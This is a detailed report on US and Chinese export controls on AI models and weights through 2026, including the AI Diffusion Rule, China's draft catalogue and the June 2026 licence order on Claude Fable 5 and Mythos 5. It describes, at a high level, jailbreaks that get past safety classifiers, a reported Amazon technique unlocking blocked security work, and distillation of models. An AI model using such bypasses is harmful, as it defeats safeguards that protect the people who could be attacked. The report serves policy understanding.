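# US and Chinese Export Controls and Bans on AI Models

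## How an AI model crosses a border and who can stop it

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. The United States first applied them to AI hardware. In October 2022, and again a year later, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the export rules to certain models by requiring a licence. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent a letter that cut foreigners off from two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Four months later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed adding the most capable Chinese models to a list of technologies that need permission to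 be exported.

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but an AI model is harder to control because it is at once a file, a service that people use over the internet, and its makers' know-how. A control designed for the file may miss the service and the know-how.

### What there is to control

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which store what the model has learned. During training, computers adjust the weights a little at a time, over vast quantities of text, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. MOFCOM's draft sets one of its thresholds at two trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive.

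Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to find a model's weights. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The Chinese draft has an alternative threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100), would reach it in under twelve days if they ran without pause, though real training runs are slower. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but regulators like it because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

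The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data, within the terms of the developer's licence, though Shivam notes that they do not necessarily get the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. The developer of a closed-weight model sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets customers' own software send requests to the model, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

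An article in the National Law Review noted in the summer of 2026 that the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are open. This difference probably explains much about the controls each government has chosen. An American company can cut off access to a closed model, and Washington can order it to do so. A Chinese laboratory can't cut off access to an open model after publishing it, so Beijing has to act before publication.

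### Five routes out of a country

A model's capability can leave a country through published weights, a transfer of the weights to one recipient abroad, hosted access, the model's outputs, or people.

Publication is the simplest way for a model to cross a border. The developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, and anyone can copy them. Before release, the developer can withhold the weights, and its government can require a licence or forbid publication. Afterwards neither can do much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall released weights, and that users can get round the safeguards by further training (fine-tuning) or crafted prompts (jailbreaking). A government can still forbid its own companies to host or use the model, but copies elsewhere remain. The American and Chinese governments have nonetheless been lenient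 about publication. The American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. China's draft controls exclude AI technology already in the public domain, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

A developer may instead send the weights to a single recipient, such as a foreign bank that wants to run the model on its own machines, or to the developer's own data centre abroad, where the model can answer nearby customers faster. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats both as exports of technology under the Chinese draft. Delivery to the bank is an export even if the developer keeps all the intellectual property. Copying the weights to the developer's own foreign servers is also an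 export, because the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, though China's Ministry of Commerce proposes an automatic licence for this case. The US definition starts similarly. *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, begins with any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.

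The developer can refuse such a transfer, and the licensing office can block it. Whether it can be undone later depends on who holds the copy. A company can wipe its own servers. A contract can require the bank to delete the file, but it is hard to check that the bank kept no duplicate, and no contract binds a thief who copied the weights. Weights also go abroad in slimmed-down models that run on a phone or laptop. MOFCOM would leave these models outside the controls, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the ministry has not defined in technical terms which on-device versions qualify, and that a product label will not settle the question.

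With hosted access, foreign users receive a model's answers but not its weights. The provider can close an account, block a country or turn the model off within minutes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. A shutdown prevents future use, but users keep the answers they already have. Lawyers dispute whether American export law applies to a model that never leaves American servers. For Chinese models, MOFCOM says that use through an API, an app or a web page falls outside the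 proposed controls, according to a Q&A that the technology news site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

In distillation, a developer with hosted access to a stronger model collects its answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability without moving its weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The warning is an accusation, and how much ability distillation transfers is a separate question. The provider is best placed to interfere, by spotting unusual volumes of requests and closing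 the accounts behind them. Its government can threaten the companies responsible. Neither can take back answers already in someone's training data, or recall the capability once the new model's developer publishes its weights.

The last route is to share the technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which American law treats as an export, called a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists visual inspection and spoken or written exchanges as forms of release. An engineer on a work visa in California who reads controlled source code has therefore received an export, and her employer may need a licence first. Her nationality matters because BIS treats the release as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according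 to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreign national in the United States is also exempt. The employer can deny someone access and BIS can refuse the licence, but neither can take back what a person has already learned. China's interim rules also require a company to register when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a listed technology that stays in China.

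### How a licence works

An American exporter first classifies the item using BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology, which gives each entry a code. The code, destination, recipient and intended use determine whether the exporter needs a licence. If it does, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then approves, approves with conditions or refuses. A rule can make approval or refusal more likely in advance. The January 2025 rule, for example, created code 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models and required a licence to export them anywhere, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allied countries. BIS did not enforce the rule and formally removed the code in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Rules also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters that meet set conditions ship without applying.

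BIS can require a licence for exports to a particular recipient. If it puts a foreign organisation on its Entity List, exporters need a licence to send that organisation US-controlled items, including many that they could send to others in the same country without one. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies the company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a public rule or consulting anyone. BIS used one in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. According to the National Law Review article, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors.

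MOFCOM's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists technologies that may not leave China and technologies that need a licence to leave. Companies may export anything else freely once they have filed the contract. The October draft, Announcement 48, would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, six of them as prohibited. These include AI systems that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and models trained on what Chinese law classes as "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). MOFCOM promises automatic licences for open-source releases and some other transfers, which it describes as 即报即出, roughly "file it and it goes". Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, finds it unclear what this means in practice. One part of the announcement took effect immediately,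 and since 16 October 2026 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Registration informs the ministry of the transaction, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against confusing it with a licence.

Besides controlling exports, a government can keep out a foreign model it distrusts, under different laws that bind different people. In an order made public on 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove those they had, along with other suppliers' tools built on DeepSeek's models (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). The department acted under a 2018 federal purchasing statute because it was worried about data flowing to servers in China and flaws in the software. The order does not bind private companies or individuals (Outlook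 India, *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems*). An American firm can still download DeepSeek's weights, and nothing changes for a user in Germany.

### Who decides in each capital

BIS handles most of the paperwork in Washington, enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department licenses arms and military technical data under separate rules and has a say in BIS's reviews. The Treasury runs sanctions, which bar Americans from dealing with named foreign parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models, according to an article in Lawfare. Homeland Security handles what civilian agencies may buy and run, while the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence do the same for national security systems. The division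 is looser in practice. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule on remote access to advanced chips, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

In China, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issue the catalogue. It is based on foreign-trade law and, Akin stresses, is separate from China's controls on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), which MOFCOM also administers. Companies must clear generative-AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. The regulator also supervises transfers of data out of the country, so a developer whose hosted service needs no export licence may still have to comply with its rules on users' personal data. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, exporting the weights of a model trained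 on data that the state classes as "important" may need a licence even if the data never leaves China.

### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with controls on some closed model weights | *The Open-Weight Paradox* |
| 9 April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip exports to China | National Law Review |
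| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | National Law Review |
| 13–15 January 2026 | The Commerce Department moves exports of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review | National Law Review |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Khawam |
| 26 June 2026 | A second letter exempts "trusted partners" | National Law Review |
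| 1 July 2026 | Access to Fable 5 resumes | National Law Review |
| 24 July 2026 | Homeland Security signs its order against DeepSeek products | IBTimes UK |
| September 2026 | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models | ExecutiveGov |
| 16 October 2026 | China issues Announcement 48 and begins interim registration | Jincheng Tongda & Neal |
| 19 October 2026 | Homeland Security makes the DeepSeek order public | IBTimes UK |
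| 15 November 2026 | China's consultation on the draft catalogue closes | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |
| 3 December 2026 | China's revised catalogue is still a proposal | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |

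## The US rule on model weights, issued in January 2025 and never enforced

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. Most of the rule limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy from American companies, but a much shorter part created what Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls the first-ever export controls on AI model weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. No company ever had to ask for a licence under it, so its text is the only evidence of what the control on weights would have done.

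### What the control covered

Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *The Open-Weight Paradox* estimates that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. If so, the control may not have covered any model that existed when it was issued.

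Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and curating training data did not, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Generating synthetic data, which is training data that one model produces for another, can take a lot of computing, and these definitions alone leave it unclear whether that computing counted.

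According to Perkins Coie, 4E091 also covered private models that a developer made by further training someone else's open model, if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (a quarter of the main threshold) or more than 25% of the total.

The exemption for published weights applied only if the developer made them available to the public without restricting further dissemination.

BIS also tied the threshold to progress in open models. 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt, presumably because there is little point in refusing foreign buyers a model weaker than one they can download for free. Developers could classify their own models or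 ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt.

This test compares the computing used to train models, though, not their performance. If an open model had reached the frontier with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the threshold would not have moved. On a literal reading, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then have needed a licence even if it performed worse than the open one. BIS never had to decide such a case.

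### Who could receive weights

BIS (2025) waived the worldwide licence requirement for companies from Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The location of the recipient's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, mattered more than the location of the servers. If it stored the weights securely, a company from one of these places could hold them anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, a BIS list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

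The presumption of denial for companies from anywhere else covered China, but also India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. The rule was less strict about chips for countries in a middle group, such as the last five. BIS would presume approval of chip exports to each of these countries until that country had used up an allocation equivalent to about 49,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. The rule had no such allocation for weights.

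The rule did not require laboratories in listed countries to get licences for foreign staff who were permanent regular employees. An Indian engineer at an American laboratory could therefore work with weights that the laboratory could not send to an Indian company. BIS also stated, in its conditions for approved data-centre operators, that it was not prohibiting access to models through an API and would do so only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

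To store the weights, an operator had to meet the US government's security baseline for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and have an accredited outside assessor attest to this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave them. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet these standards.

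### Weights made outside the United States

A control on exports from American territory would have missed a model trained in Paris or Abu Dhabi, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Weights above the threshold came under US jurisdiction if they were the product of a "plant" outside the United States, in this case a data centre, that used advanced chips or servers subject to US export rules. The alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that these chips and servers counted as the plant's "major components".

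A French developer that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips could have sent the weights to a German company under the exception. Sending them to a Saudi company would have required BIS's permission, with a presumption of denial, even if no American had worked on the model. Fine-tuning the model, or quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision to make the file smaller), would not have lifted the restriction. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes the control as covering weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology or equipment. Most large training runs outside China in 2025 probably used such chips.

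BIS also added a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters about training runs that could end in such an export. A cloud provider helping a company from an unlisted country train a model above the threshold was expected to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A provider that did not ask risked aiding a violation.

### An example: a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations

If an American developer trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, and matching the best open model would take fewer operations than that, the weights would fall under 4E091. The developer would need a licence or an exception to send them abroad.

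It first wants to put a copy in a data centre in Norway, a listed country. If the developer owns the data centre, or a Norwegian company takes the weights, the exception applies and the developer doesn't have to file an application with BIS. The data centre still has to meet the storage conditions. But if the recipient is the Norwegian subsidiary of a Brazilian bank, the exception doesn't apply because the parent is Brazilian, and BIS would presume that an application should be denied.

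Brazil was not a listed country and is not in Group D:5. The developer could copy the weights to its own secure data centre in São Paulo without a licence, and so could a Norwegian company with a data centre there. A Brazilian cloud company in the same city would face a presumption of denial, even with the same guards and equipment. The Brazilian bank's staff could still use the model through the API as much as they liked.

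The exception would not have covered a data centre in Shanghai, whoever owned it. If the developer had instead published the weights, anyone in Oslo, São Paulo or Shanghai could have downloaded them, and no licence would have been needed.

### The case for the rule and the case against

BIS based the control mostly on what it expected models to become able to do. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist in mass surveillance. Its most concrete example was a model, trained on chemical or biological data, that gives a non-expert protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon. The White House's *Ensuring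 U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claimed that "countries of concern" were already using AI, including American-made AI, in such ways.

Theft is the strongest reason to control weights in particular, because a developer cannot cut off a thief's access the way it can close a customer's account. The rule's storage conditions and its preference for companies from allied countries make sense as protections against theft. They do much less to stop a foreign customer from using a hosted model for help with a cyberattack.

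Most of the industry's public complaints were about chips. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the administration had rushed the rule "without robust stakeholder engagement", FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. He warned that the chip controls would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle of Nvidia said the rule would control hardware already found in gaming PCs and "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Mondaq notes that AI companies were divided, and some publicly supported the rule.

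On the charge of haste, BIS had explained in the rule's preamble that it was delaying compliance until May so that companies could first study the rule and comment on it. Oxman's complaint, however, was about consultation before the rule was issued. On competitiveness, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the rule would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while the United States continued to share the benefits of AI with partner countries. Her claim about sharing those benefits was easier to defend for Norway than for Poland or India.

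*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a different criticism, that the exemptions left the control on weights "largely symbolic". This is true of open models, which a Chinese laboratory could have downloaded however capable they were. But the developers of the leading American models keep their weights closed for commercial reasons, and the control would have applied to them once their training runs passed 10²⁶ operations. It is harder to say how much the control would have changed, since these companies already had good reasons not to share their weights with outsiders.

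### How the rule ended

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS said in its press release that the rule had "stifled American innovation", burdened industry unnecessarily and strained diplomatic relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, according to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These objections apply most clearly to the chip quotas. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

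The formal notice took eighteen months, and 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them. In 2026 GAO accepted the Commerce Department's position that it had only begun a rescission, but found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule and that BIS had not submitted it to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

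BIS drafted a replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". It sent the rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reported that the draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department had said a week earlier that it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

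BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule released in mid-November 2026, which was written to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the deleted provisions as the country tiers for chips, the controls on weights, and the related licence exceptions and authorisations. BIS stated in the November rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The repeal was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November.

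### What control on weights remains

No US rule now requires a licence for model weights based on the computing used to train them, although China's draft of October 2026 uses the January 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The remaining US controls depend on the recipient and the purpose. BIS can still use the Entity List and is-informed letters, and older end-use controls remain in force. BIS has warned Americans that they may need authorisation for work they know could help train AI models for companies based in China and other Group D:5 countries.

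The American developer in the example could therefore send its weights to the Brazilian bank without a licence, unless the bank was on a restricted list or BIS had told the developer that it needed one. The developer would still need to take more care with an unlisted company in Shanghai, because of the controls on military and weapons-related uses, but the size of the training run would no longer matter.

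## The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Biden administration's control on model weights still let people abroad use American models over the internet. Seventeen months later, the Trump administration restricted that use for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement eighteen days later.

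### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that took the opposite approach. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR calls the signed version scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

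*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, is mostly about defending government and other critical computer systems against attackers who use AI. In its third section, on new models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sixty days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers of such models could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of its standards institute.

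Trump added that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That limit applies only to the section, and elsewhere in the order he preserved each department's existing legal powers. Lutnick could therefore still use the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), as he did ten days later.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. On 27 February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the National Law Review. A district court blocked parts of these measures on 26 March. Anthropic nonetheless says it worked closely with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on the approach behind the June order. It is not known whether the dispute influenced the letter.

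### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 came with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described Fable 5 as the first widespread release from a significantly more powerful tier of models.

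Anthropic made two versions because the underlying model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Someone defending a hospital's network would look for these flaws to repair them, but an attacker could use the model to find the same flaws and break in.

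Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for potentially harmful requests and answers and block the model from responding when they detect one. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A request that narrowly got past them would then probably be harmless too. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

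Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of prohibited abilities. Anthropic warned at the release that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were possible on every company's models.

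### The warning from Amazon

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so most of what is known about the order's cause comes from Anthropic and reporters' sources. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government considered this a way to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. The administration's position was that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

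Anthropic denied that the technique unlocked anything dangerous. On 12 June it said that Fable 5 had identified a small number of minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. By then it had tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

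If these results are right, the letter denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot check them against the Amazon report because it is not public. The tests also cover only one technique. An official could accept all the results and still worry that a variation on it would unlock more, because Fable 5 had more capabilities to unlock than the weaker models did. Anthropic's best evidence against that worry is that its testers did not find a universal jailbreak, but the public had only three days to look for one.

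The Amazon report also does not explain why the letter restricted Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is not an obvious reason to restrict a model that had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected organisations. Officials may have had a different concern about Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they had objected to Anthropic releasing Mythos to partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

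### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence "until further notice" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. It explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

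A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country. Lutnick included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States. It applied to any destination and to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and organisations not incorporated in the US, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

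The order was an is-informed letter, the kind that BIS had sent Nvidia about its H20 chip. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), Lutnick cited two grounds. One is a section of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether these powers cover access to a model that stays on American servers.

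The requirement was much stricter than the January 2025 rule. Lutnick made no exception for companies from allied countries or for a laboratory's own foreign staff, and he included use through an API. Anthropic would have needed a licence before a British bank, a Japanese government agency or an Iranian company could use the models. But he restricted only two named models from one company, while the 2025 rule would have covered any closed model above its threshold.

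### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using either model, so Anthropic could in principle have kept serving them. But the requirement took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both for all users. Its other models stayed available.

To comply with the order, Anthropic would have needed to know both where a user was and what passport or residence permit the user held. Companies routinely block whole countries by estimating a visitor's location from their network address, but this could not distinguish an Indian engineer in Ohio from an American colleague in the same office. Lutnick's wording covered any destination as well as any foreign person, so on a literal reading, an American using Fable 5 in Berlin was also receiving an export.

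Business accounts made this harder, because the customer was an American company but its employees used the model, and checking the company's incorporation papers would not have revealed which of them were foreign. The same difficulty applied to Mythos 5, even though Anthropic knew each of the few organisations that had it.

The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models at work without a licence, even at the company's offices in the United States. This presumably included foreign members of the teams responsible for the safeguards that worried the government. Anthropic has not said in its two posts how many staff this affected or whether it applied for any licences.

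Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

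### Two weeks of talks

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. On Sunday 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

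Anthropic's representatives met virtually with officials, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Anthropic also reviewed the report and its evidence with Amazon. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily before sending the letter. The answer would help settle the dispute over whether Anthropic had ignored the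 warning. They asked for a reply by 26 June.

### Mythos 5 returns to approved organisations

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that adequate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees.

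Because of the exemption for employees, Anthropic only had to confirm that a user worked for one of the listed organisations, not check the user's nationality. Its staff on work visas could also use Mythos 5 again. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

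Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again first. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version made for the public. This makes some sense because the government could examine a hundred institutions one by one, whereas releasing Fable 5 meant relying on its safeguards to prevent misuse by anyone in the world.

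Commerce Secretary Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of organisations at any time, so a hospital on the list, for example, could lose access to Mythos 5 whenever he chose. The remaining requirements would stay in effect until further notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

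### The controls end and Fable 5 comes back

On the evening of Tuesday 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick had sent a third letter, which reporters saw but the department did not publish. He wrote that he was withdrawing the controls and that exports of the Mythos and Fable models no longer required a licence, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. On X, he said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an executive order that had offered developers a voluntary process four weeks earlier.

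Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users worldwide on Anthropic's website, programming tools and API. Anthropic said it would restore access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. The model had been public for three days before it was withdrawn for nearly three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

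Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to only some of its previous users, the American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to other Project Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. In late July the model was still limited to approved US institutions, according to the National Law Review.

This limit seems to have had a different basis from the June restrictions. If Reuters' account of the third letter is complete, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but there was still an understanding that it would consult the government about releases. Anthropic had just lost its two best products for several weeks, so it had good reason to keep to that understanding, whether or not it was legally binding.

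### What Anthropic changed and promised

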